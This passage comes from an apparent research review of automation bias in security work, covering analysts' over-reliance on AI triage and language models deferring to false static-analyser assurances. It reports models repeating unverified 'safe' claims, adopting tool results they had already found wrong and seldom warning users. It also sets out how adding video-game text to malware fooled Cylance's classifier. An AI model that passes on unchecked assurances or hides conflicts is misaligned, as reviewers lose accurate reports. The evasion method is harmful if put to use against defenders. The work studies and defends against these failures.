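The lack of any effect on factual criteria is a reason for caution in applying the result to security, because whether an alert came from an attack is a question of fact, while whether an idea deserves a second look is partly a matter of taste. But analysts also have to use judgement when the evidence in an alert is ambiguous. The two tasks are also similar in that people seldom see an idea they wrongly rejected or an alert they wrongly closed again.

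A language model produces both its verdict and its rationale by generating plausible text. As Lane and colleagues point out, the rationale does not show how the model reached the verdict. In the alert from the accounts department, "this matches the nightly macro" sounds equally plausible whether or not the macro ran. Coherence is therefore a poor guide for an analyst judging whether an explanation is correct, because wrong explanations are almost as coherent as correct ones. She may also feel that she has checked the alert after reading a detailed explanation of it.

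Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also found in a large classification experiment that written explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. The explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy over the prediction alone. The persuasiveness of the explanation made no meaningful difference to accuracy either.

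*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found that even placebo explanations raised confidence in the verdict, so the gain came from the presence of text and not from its content. In one of the five tasks, real explanations cut accuracy from 30% to 15%. The readers in that study were language models standing in for people, so the results are only weak evidence of how people behave. DHInsights (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions. It reports that adding explanations to an AI's prediction could do more harm than good in some situations.

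People may also choose not to read an explanation. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers reviewing real applications for $10,000. They often chose not to see why the AI had rated one applicant riskier than another, though the explanation might have shown that race or gender played a part. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on repayment. A security analyst whose manager counts closed alerts may have a similar reason to skip the AI's explanations.

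### Explanations that make checking cheap

Checking an AI tool's verdict is worthwhile when it takes less time than the analyst would lose, on average, by accepting the verdict unchecked. Suppose that a missed intrusion takes 40 hours to clean up and that 1% of "harmless" verdicts are wrong. Accepting a verdict then loses an average of 24 minutes, so a 10-minute check is worth doing. If a well-written paragraph convinces the analyst that only 0.2% are wrong, she estimates the loss at about 5 minutes and skips the check, although the real risk is still 1%. If the tool also links each claim to the log line behind it and the check takes 2 minutes, the check is worth doing even by her mistaken estimate.

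So an explanation can discourage checking by making the verdict seem safer, or encourage it by making the evidence quicker to reach. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on simulated security alerts. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students, each handled 16 alerts, four in each style. A "counterfactual" explanation stated what would have changed the verdict, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. It sometimes included sliders for trying other values.

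| Style of explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People worked fastest with the written rationale, but they sometimes accepted it uncritically, and novices tended to over-trust it. Counterfactuals let people test the tool's reasoning and raised accuracy by 7 points over the rationale, but took 4.5 seconds longer per alert. Across the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs reports for large enterprises, that adds nearly four hours of work.

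The highest-scoring style also included a written rationale, but people had to open it. Perhaps prose does less harm when someone asks for it with a question in mind. This style's lead over counterfactuals was small enough to be due to chance. Rajhans did not report accuracy separately for alerts on which the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from her results which style helped people catch its mistakes. She also had no group without explanations, and she calls her design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

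Carefully selected written analysis can also improve how people rely on an AI. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI's recommendations to help predict incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. In each case, an algorithm chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show, nudging people towards the decision it estimated to be best, which sometimes differed from the AI's recommendation. People became more accurate and relied on the AI more appropriately. For this to work in a SOC, the algorithm would need a good estimate of when the AI's verdict on an alert is wrong, which is hardest to get for a new kind of attack.

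### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when the advice appears. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think the problem through. In the most direct form, the analyst records her own verdict on the raw alert before the tool shows its verdict, then decides whether to change hers. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) traces this design to research on anchoring, the tendency of people's later judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. Other forms delay the advice or show it only on request.

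Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than the usual approach of showing an explanation beside the recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited disproportionately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption adds mental load and can lower performance. If analysts must enter a verdict before seeing the tool's, those who find this tiresome may start entering any verdict just to see the tool's answer.

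The timings in Microsoft's phishing trial give a rough estimate of how much longer analysts would take if they had to judge each email before seeing the agent's verdict. Analysts who could not see the verdict spent about 0.6 minutes longer on each harmless email, although that difference could be due to chance. Analysts who decide first would need at least that much extra time. This would add about nine hours for the emails that the agent would label harmless in every 1,000 reports, not counting time spent comparing the analysts' verdicts with the agent's.

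An analyst who decides before seeing the agent's verdict might catch more of what the agent missed. If analysts who decided first judged emails the same way as those who never saw the agent's verdicts, the trial's percentages imply that they would find about 20 of the 24 phishing emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless, up from 13. They would also raise about 180 more false alarms. In practice, they would change some of their first verdicts after seeing the agent's, so both increases would probably be smaller.

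Deciding first is also likely to help only where people judge well without the tool. Unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial recognised most of the planted phishing emails, so their first verdicts were worth keeping, but unaided participants in the CSIRO study did much worse on intrusions. People can also become anchored to their own wrong answers, and the CSIRO participants already kept wrong answers despite correct advice more often than they gave up right ones.

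A SOC could limit the extra work by requiring a first verdict only on a random sample of alerts, or on those where a missed attack would do the most damage. The SOC would also have a record of the analyst's first verdict, the tool's verdict and the final decision for each of these alerts. If it included planted attacks among them, it could count how often its own analysts abandon a correct first verdict.

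## How checking lapses in working security teams

Outside experiments, usually nobody records whether an analyst opened the log. Evidence about checking at work comes mostly from interviews and surveys, plus a few studies of analysts' queries and finished reports.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

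### The risk they rated highest

Each interviewee sketched an ideal workflow that included a language model, then argued against it. The researchers next presented five risks: invented facts, bias, performance that worsens over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through. Earlier studies had found SOC staff more worried about false alarms. One security chief said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

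This ranking covers only the five risks on the researchers' list, and hearing over-reliance described may have made it seem more pressing to interviewees. The list left out deliberate attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, which many interviewees raised themselves.

One SOC manager described how reviews might lapse. People use a language model in daily life, find that it works and begin to trust it. They then use it in security work, where it also works, and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier, right? And then they skip it again". Over time, the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This was a prediction, but a few interviewees admitted that they don't always verify a model's output.

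Thurner and colleagues grouped the interviewees' explanations for over-reliance into seven human factors:

| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, behaviour drifts towards uncritical acceptance |
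| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut through a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less attention left for critical judgement |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be logically coherent |
| Identification | People who share a decision with an AI feel less accountable for it |

Some of these fit the experimental results, especially the influence of a coherent explanation. The evidence on expertise is less clear. Interviewees thought juniors trusted the tools more, but the aviation research found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Experts screening health innovations also followed GPT-4 as readily as volunteers did. Familiarisation and normalisation take months, so an hour-long experiment could not have tested either.

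Interviewees also disagreed about who should use the tools. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought the tools help juniors most. One engineer was pleased that juniors now ask a searchable knowledge base instead of asking senior staff. This saves time, but it also removes a chance for senior staff to notice mistakes.

### What analysts say about trust

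People's accounts of how they check output are weak evidence, and Thurner and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have overstated how thoroughly they do it. In the Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues collected, 55 of 58 opinions about the tools' reliability were negative. Yet the senior analyst who wrote "trust but verify" also reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Two minutes is long enough to read a summary and look at a record or two, but not to repeat a 45-minute investigation. Most of the 45 minutes may have been spent collecting evidence, in which case the analyst could still be checking the output properly in the shorter time.

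Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They conclude that analysts were consistently willing to accept less accurate output when its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They give no survey figure for this. Their main support is one analyst's remark that information that is 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience which times those were. But analysts can learn this only if they find out about the mistakes, and they seldom see a wrongly closed alert again.

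Several interviewees also said they skip long explanations during triage and look for the next step. If they do this in practice, an analyst may decide whether to close an alert without reading a careful account of the evidence.

### What their queries and reports reveal

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems, and had volunteered for the pilot. Most queries asked for help understanding technical data, such as what a command does, or improving a piece of writing. The researchers conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the high-stakes decisions for themselves.

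This version of GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, so it could not have investigated an alert by itself. But an analyst can depend on a model without asking it for a verdict. For example, she might close an alert because the model's answer was that the command belonged to a routine software update. Singh and colleagues studied what analysts asked but not whether they checked the answers.

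*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a more capable assistant. During a 14-month study, two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC and helped build an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. The agent could read the SOC's systems but not change them. Experienced analysts used it voluntarily for the last four months, and in over 90% of cases they reused its output in the report that closed the alert.

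The researchers found that accuracy was not enough to win analysts over, and that being able to verify the output easily seemed to matter most. They laid out the agent's evidence the way an analyst would by hand, and later added screenshots of its lookups. This makes checking easier, but a familiar layout may also make a report feel checked before anyone has read it. The 90% figure does not measure whether analysts studied the screenshots.

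### Right verdicts without the right reasons

Human review was imperfect before language models arrived. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases drawn from real alarms in their own SOC. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. The researchers prohibited AI, which this SOC did not use for triage anyway.

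The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but also gave an accurate explanation in only 22 of the 72 (31%). In one case, involving a developer's harmless network traffic, 11 of the 12 analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one could say what had caused it. Some explanations of other cases were just the alert's name or text pasted from the SIEM. Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or in the database of the organisation's computers. Two of the six cases were real attacks. In the 24 decisions on those, analysts called the attack a false alarm four times and left one answer blank.

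Some analysts may have known the reason and written it badly, and most felt they had too little time. A person choosing between two verdicts will also be right fairly often by luck. The study does not measure reliance on AI, but it suggests that an analyst who usually reaches the right verdict by intuition may not be able to tell whether a model's fluent explanation is correct when she reviews it. If the model also writes the explanation in her report, her manager can no longer tell from it whether she understood the case.

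### How a habit of not checking can form

A simple model shows how a sensible analyst could develop the habit that the SOC manager described. Suppose that a full check of a "harmless" verdict takes 10 minutes and catches any mistake, while a missed attack creates 2,000 minutes of work (about 33 hours). Checking saves time on average if more than 0.5% of these verdicts are wrong, because 0.5% of 2,000 minutes is 10 minutes.

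She doesn't know the true error rate, so she estimates it from experience. Using a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, she estimates the chance of a mistake as 1/(n + 2) after n acceptances without one. Her estimate starts at 50%, falls to 1% after 98 acceptances without a mistake and reaches 0.5% after 198. Another check then no longer seems worth the time, so she stops checking. At 20 verdicts a day, she reaches that point in ten working days.

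Her reasoning is sound only if every uneventful verdict was correct. If 2% of the "harmless" verdicts are wrong, four times the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, about four of her first 198 will be mistakes. Her chance of hearing about none of them depends on how often mistakes come to light.

| Share of mistakes she learns about | Chance of 198 uneventful acceptances in a row |
|---|---|
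| All | 2% |
| Half | 14% |
| One in ten | 67% |

She will learn about all of them if she does the full check every time, but may learn about very few if she is already skipping most checks.

Once she has stopped checking, her estimate keeps falling whatever the true rate is. After 1,000 uneventful acceptances, it is about 0.1%. If someone then traces an intrusion back to one of her closed alerts, the same formula raises it only to 0.2%, still too low to make her start checking again. Real people don't calculate like this, and a bad incident might frighten an analyst into checking everything for a while. But her record of uneventful acceptances also describes only the past, so she can't tell from it if the vendor changes the model or an attacker learns to mislead it.

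As one engineer told Thurner and colleagues, over-reliance would not matter if a model never made errors. But when a model is wrong only occasionally, analysts get fewer reminders to check it.

Skipping checks can be reasonable, however. In the large SOC where only about 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks, any filter better than chance would be wrong in fewer than 0.01% of its "harmless" verdicts. Spending 10 minutes checking each one would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did more harm than losing 100,000 minutes, or about 1,700 hours, of staff time. A serious breach might do that much harm, but a minor one would not. A SOC therefore needs to choose which verdicts people must check, because they will probably stop following a rule to check everything.

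### Safeguards recommended and safeguards used

Interviewees recommended many safeguards that their own SOCs did not have. Almost all mentioned giving the model access to the organisation's own data through a retrieval store, but only one reported doing so. Several suggested training a model further on security data, but none had done it. They also recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their SOC. One security chief said employees had got round the rules by forwarding data to private email accounts and pasting it into ChatGPT.

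Human review was an exception, as interviewees described it as standing practice, and one engineer said that experienced colleagues checked the model's output by hand. It is also the safeguard most vulnerable to the habit described in the model above. Most interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That should reduce missed attacks, but it gives analysts more alerts to check, and interviewees gave time pressure as one reason for over-reliance.

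Many interviewees felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the tools anyway. Thurner and colleagues call for field studies of which safeguards work in practice. Without such studies, the best available way to judge a safeguard is to ask what it would change for an analyst who has stopped checking.

### Seeded test alerts

A supervisor can plant a realistic attack in the queue, attach a false "harmless" verdict and tell the analyst afterwards whether she caught it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted attacks address the weakness in the analyst's reasoning because she now hears about mistakes she accepted. If planted mistakes make up 1% of the verdicts she sees and she accepts everything, her estimate of the error rate will settle near 1%, twice the level at which she would stop checking.

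Teams can also use planted mistakes to measure how well analysts check. If analysts accept 46 of 100 planted mistakes, the share they accept in the long run is probably between 36% and 56%. For a team that handles 300 verdicts a day, a planting rate of 1% adds three cases and about half an hour of checking a day.

Analysts may learn to recognise the planted cases, and catching familiar attacks is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar ones. Because a planted mistake does no damage, analysts have a reason to care about it only if managers act on the results. The supervisor must be able to withdraw the case before anyone disconnects a working computer.

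### Random audits

In a random audit, a reviewer reinvestigates a sample of closed alerts. Unlike planted cases, the sample can include real attacks that nobody thought to test for. The reviewer should not see the AI's explanation first, since it could mislead her as it may have misled the analyst.

Audits need large samples to show that mistakes are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of closed alerts were closed by mistake, reviewers must check about 600 and find no mistakes, which takes 100 hours at 10 minutes each. Even if all 198 of the analyst's acceptances had been correct, they would not rule out an error rate of 1.5% with 95% confidence. Audits work best on queues where mistakes are fairly common, such as reported phishing emails. Where real attacks are very rare, reviewers will learn more by sampling heavily from alerts about the attacks that would do the most harm.

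### Required evidence

A SOC can require analysts to cite the log record that supports their verdict before they close an alert. In the accounts department case, the analyst would have to enter when the nightly macro last ran. This makes it harder to skip the check unnoticed and gives a later reviewer something specific to verify.

The rule fails if people can satisfy it by copying. When Moosmann and colleagues tested analysts, some pasted in the SIEM's own text, and an agent like the one Banstola and colleagues built could fill in the field automatically. Some interviewees wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so they could check them. But one analyst said the model's citations are not always reliable, and an engineer warned that its output can be persuasive even when it is wrong. The rule is more useful if analysts have to find the record themselves and auditors sometimes open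 it.

### Second review

Some security operations centres (SOCs) already require two people to approve a playbook (a written procedure for responding to an incident). They could also require two people to approve closed alerts. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict accepted it 46% of the time. If two reviewers each accepted 46% of such verdicts independently, both would accept about 21% of them.

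Two reviewers are unlikely to be independent if they read the same AI summary and the second can see that the first has approved it. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there, much as interviewees said people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 46% even though the SOC pays for two reviews. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict would help, and the cost may be reasonable for alerts on the most important systems. Some interviewees suggested using a second model as the reviewer, which helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

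### What the EU AI Act requires

Practitioners in the EU gave Thurner and colleagues contradictory accounts of the law. One analyst believed there were no regulations, while an engineer considered regulations "showstoppers" for automation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once those rules apply, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much, particularly when it supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight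 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to keep people checking. The analyst in the model could understand it well and still stop checking after 198 acceptances without incident, because her own record appears to justify stopping. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's mistakes.

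Most SOC tools probably fall outside the high-risk class. The Act's list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity, but recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. However, the list also includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which might cover some products that watch employees for signs of data theft. An ordinary copilot that sorts alerts about outside attackers would probably not qualify, so Article 14 would not oblige its provider to guard against automation bias.

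## Language models that trust a scanner too much

Software reviewers often pair a language model with a static analyser, a program that inspects code for flaws without running it. The model relies on the analyser's output to decide whether the code is vulnerable, then writes a report for a person. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models notice when the analyser is wrong. Most models checked false warnings far more often than false assurances that the code was safe.

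### The experiment

Liu and Gao used C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A good auditor flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. The study covered 916 pairs and 16,572 audits, using eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

The researchers wrote their own analyser so that they would know which of its notes were true. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, it lists the conditions that the code guarantees and those that it doesn't. The models audited functions under six conditions:

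- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance, which told the model that a vulnerable function contained the missing check
- a false alarm, which told the model that a repaired function lacked a check it did contain

One vulnerable function used a number as an array index without checking that it wasn't negative. According to the false note, line 12 made this check, but line 12 only returned −1. A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the function.

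### False assurances and false alarms

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points in the two configurations tested, which could be chance. Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. The table shows the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
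|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with true notes. False alarms made it more accurate, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on 29 functions and could be due to chance.

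Accuracy can hide deference in a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable, because a false alarm can hardly make it flag more. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

Both rises are measured against true notes about the same operations. The asymmetry would be zero if a model followed both kinds of false note equally. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). False assurances raised "safe" verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer vulnerable functions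 after false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

Two features of the experiment's design may exaggerate how much the false assurances misled the models. On a vulnerable function, the true notes could include a warning about the missing check, so replacing them with a false assurance could also remove a useful hint. The relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points compared with no notes, though that gain could be due to chance. Roughly half of its 11-point fall may therefore come from losing the hint. The prompt also told the models that the analysis was "exact for this function's code", which may have made them more likely to rely on it. But the same statement applied to the alarms, so it can't easily explain why the models responded differently to alarms and assurances.

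### Not checking, or unable to check

Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. The models typically responded to an alarm by quoting the check they found at the flagged line, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact without looking further. The exception was qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. False assurances also lowered its detection by only 1 point.

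When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes, without auditing the function, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. In the audits, then, it had mostly failed to check claims that it could have refuted. Difficulty still played some part, since a model can refute an alarm by finding one check but must rule out every possible check to refute an assurance. Among 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with both kinds of false note, it refuted every false claim in 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

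In the same test, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of true warnings, but only 2% of true guarantees. A company that uses a model to filter out an analyser's false alarms could therefore lose real ones too.

### What reduced the deference

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the same notes. The table gives the change in deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions under false assurances, in percentage points.

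| Change to the audit | First test | Test on new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 | – |
| Remove all the analyser's guarantees | no effect | – |
| Reword guarantees as claims "to verify" | +18 | +8 |
| Print the source line that each note cites | no effect | – |
| Check notes in a separate call and remove refuted ones | +6 | – |
| Check notes in a separate call and list refuted ones as contradicted | +13 | +12 |
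| Have the model commit to a verdict before it sees the notes | +5 | – |
| Commit first, then show separately checked notes | +6 | – |

When Liu and Gao retested rewording the guarantees on new functions, the gain was small enough to be chance. The method had done best of four in the first test, but they had used the same 83 functions to choose it and to measure its success, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They then developed further methods on one set of functions and ran the final test once on another.

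Printing the cited line (provenance) didn't help, even though the model could then see that the line contradicted the note. Removing all guarantees lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. Having the model commit first did little against false assurances, but it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model saw all of them.

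Listing the refuted notes worked best. In the final test, it raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% without lowering its accuracy on true notes, but it doubled the number of model calls. With qwen-plus, detection rose by 6 points under false assurances and fell by 5 points under true notes, and both changes could be due to chance.

Even with this method, deepseek-chat missed about 48 of the 141 vulnerable functions. It disputed a false note in 114 answers but reached the right verdict in only about 93, so in at least 21 answers it disputed a note and still failed to call the function vulnerable.

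All of this evidence comes from short functions that the models audited in isolation, with notes that Liu and Gao made for the study. A real analyser's mistakes may be harder to refute.

### Deference to other tools

The effect of an earlier result also depends on how specific it is. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", without giving reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when the label was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE", but it also wrongly flagged 32 percentage points more of the repaired ones. Most models shifted in the same direction, but GPT 5.2 shifted the opposite way. The label mainly changed how often a model flagged code and didn't help it distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. A label without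 reasons doesn't give a model a specific line to check, which may be why alarms misled models here but not in Liu and Gao's experiment.

The problem extends beyond code review. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models solve arithmetic problems with a tool that runs code, then altered the numbers it returned. Six models adopted the wrong result 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when it came from the user. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again. When the tool was a web search, the models adopted about three quarters of the false answers, whether these came from the search or the user.

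Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption in the arithmetic task from 40.2% to 30.4%. Labelling search results as having low reliability cut adoption in the search task only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

More capable models may not solve this. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items using the links between them. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more. Yang and colleagues, however, found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents with persistently misleading tools could do worse than agents with no tool feedback.

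### Whether to call it automation bias

The models' behaviour fits the definition of automation bias. A model that judges a vulnerable function safe because of a false assurance makes a commission error. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that researchers can define a "cognitive bias" as a systematic departure from the best performance on a task, without assuming that a language model thinks.

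The usual explanations for why people trust automated tools too much apply less well to language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists people's preference for mental shortcuts, their failure to notice signs of error and their belief that the machine's judgement is better than their own. Unlike a busy analyst, a model auditing a single function has no other alerts to handle and doesn't get tired. It also can't grow complacent from one audit to the next unless it remembers earlier ones.

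Liu and Gao suggest that an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking, which resembles the explanation for automation bias in people. They also suggest two other possible causes: training models to agree with users may make them more likely to accept statements that reduce the work, and a prompt about security may make alarms more prominent. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

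Other experiments show models adopting claims that they have already found to be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic task, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted the wrong result. In most of those runs, their reasoning contained the right answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge a proposed answer in one trial and to solve the same problem with that answer supplied in another. On one type of logic puzzle, models adopted 93–100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. Strengthening or weakening a Llama model's internal signal for whether an answer was valid hardly changed its final answer, but the corresponding signal in a Gemma model did affect the answer.

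Inattention doesn't explain why someone would use an answer they had already rejected, so at least some of the models' errors seem to have a different cause. Remedies that work for people therefore need separate tests on models. For example, deciding before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance in people but gave deepseek-chat only 5 points of protection against false assurances. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, warn that terms borrowed from human psychology can narrow the solutions that researchers consider. "Automation bias" is a reasonable name for the models' behaviour, but "deference", the word Liu and Gao mostly use, implies less about its cause.

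### Three checks based on one piece of evidence

Suppose a programmer changes the code that reads image files and forgets to check the length of one field. The company's static analyser can't fully parse the new code, finds nothing and finishes normally. The review system records "static analysis: passed". A language model reads this record and writes that static analysis found no memory errors and that input lengths are checked. It also points out two minor problems elsewhere. The human reviewer sees a passed scan and a favourable AI report, asks the programmer to fix the minor problems and approves the change.

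The company's records show three approvals, by the analyser, the model and the reviewer. But the only evidence that the length check exists is a scan in which the analyser failed to read the file properly. The analyser made an omission error, and the model claimed that the check existed because the analyser had reported no problem.

Incomplete scans that look successful are common. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three widely used analysers on 20,000 samples of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ code. One of them, Semgrep, reported success on every run, although 79% of samples produced parsing or timeout messages. These messages don't prove that Semgrep skipped the faulty line. A "passed" label can then influence the model. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, detection fell by about 2 points compared with a neutral prompt when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told that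 code had passed its security checks, and by 12 points when it was told that an analysis had marked the code "SAFE".

Human reviewers may not check code that the model did not flag. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI-written review. With an AI review, developers concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

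A calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection the company could lose. Suppose the analyser misses 50 of 100 vulnerabilities. If the model and the reviewer worked independently, the model would miss 30% of those 50, and the reviewer would miss 40% of the ones the model missed.

| How often the model and the reviewer each accept the previous verdict unchecked | Vulnerabilities that pass all three checks |
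|---|---|
| Never | 6 |
| Half the time | 23 |
| Always | 50 |

Even the estimate of 6 missed vulnerabilities, which comes from multiplying the three miss rates, is probably too low, because a flaw that is hard for an analyser to find may also be hard for a model or a person to find. The real number could be several times higher.

To make the model less dependent on the analyser, the company could have it audit the code before it sees the scan, and check the analyser's guarantees against the code in a separate call. The report could also name the source of each claim and list any files that the analyser failed to read. In the example, the reviewer would then know that the image file was unchecked and that she needed to open it herself.

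## One security product on many machines: Cylance 2019 and CrowdStrike 2024

In the code-review example, three checks inside one company depended on a single scan. Thousands of companies can likewise depend on a single security product. They then risk a shared blind spot and also a shared outage, in which the product stops working or disables the computers it protects.

Cylance's antivirus software had a blind spot in 2019, and a CrowdStrike update caused an outage in 2024. Customers notice an outage within minutes but may never notice a blind spot. Some precautions against one problem make the other worse.

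### How text from a video game fooled Cylance

Older antivirus software mostly looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. BlackBerry's Cylance used a neural network to judge new files. It scored each file from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). The Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and described how the scoring worked in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

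The software converted each file into about 7,000 numbers, called features, describing properties such as its structure, its date and the text it contained. The network reduced these to 256 numbers, converted those into another 256, and calculated the score from the result. A separate mechanism could override the score if a file closely resembled any of a few dozen families of programs. Skylight Cyber thought Cylance had added these families as exceptions to correct earlier mistakes, and noticed that one of them was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to classify the game correctly, and that the network had learned to score files containing the game's text as much more likely to be harmless.

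The researchers added text from the game to a well-known hacking tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999. The tool worked as before and kept all its malicious features, but the network gave the game's text more weight. The researchers could measure this bias directly, but the explanation about retraining remains a guess.

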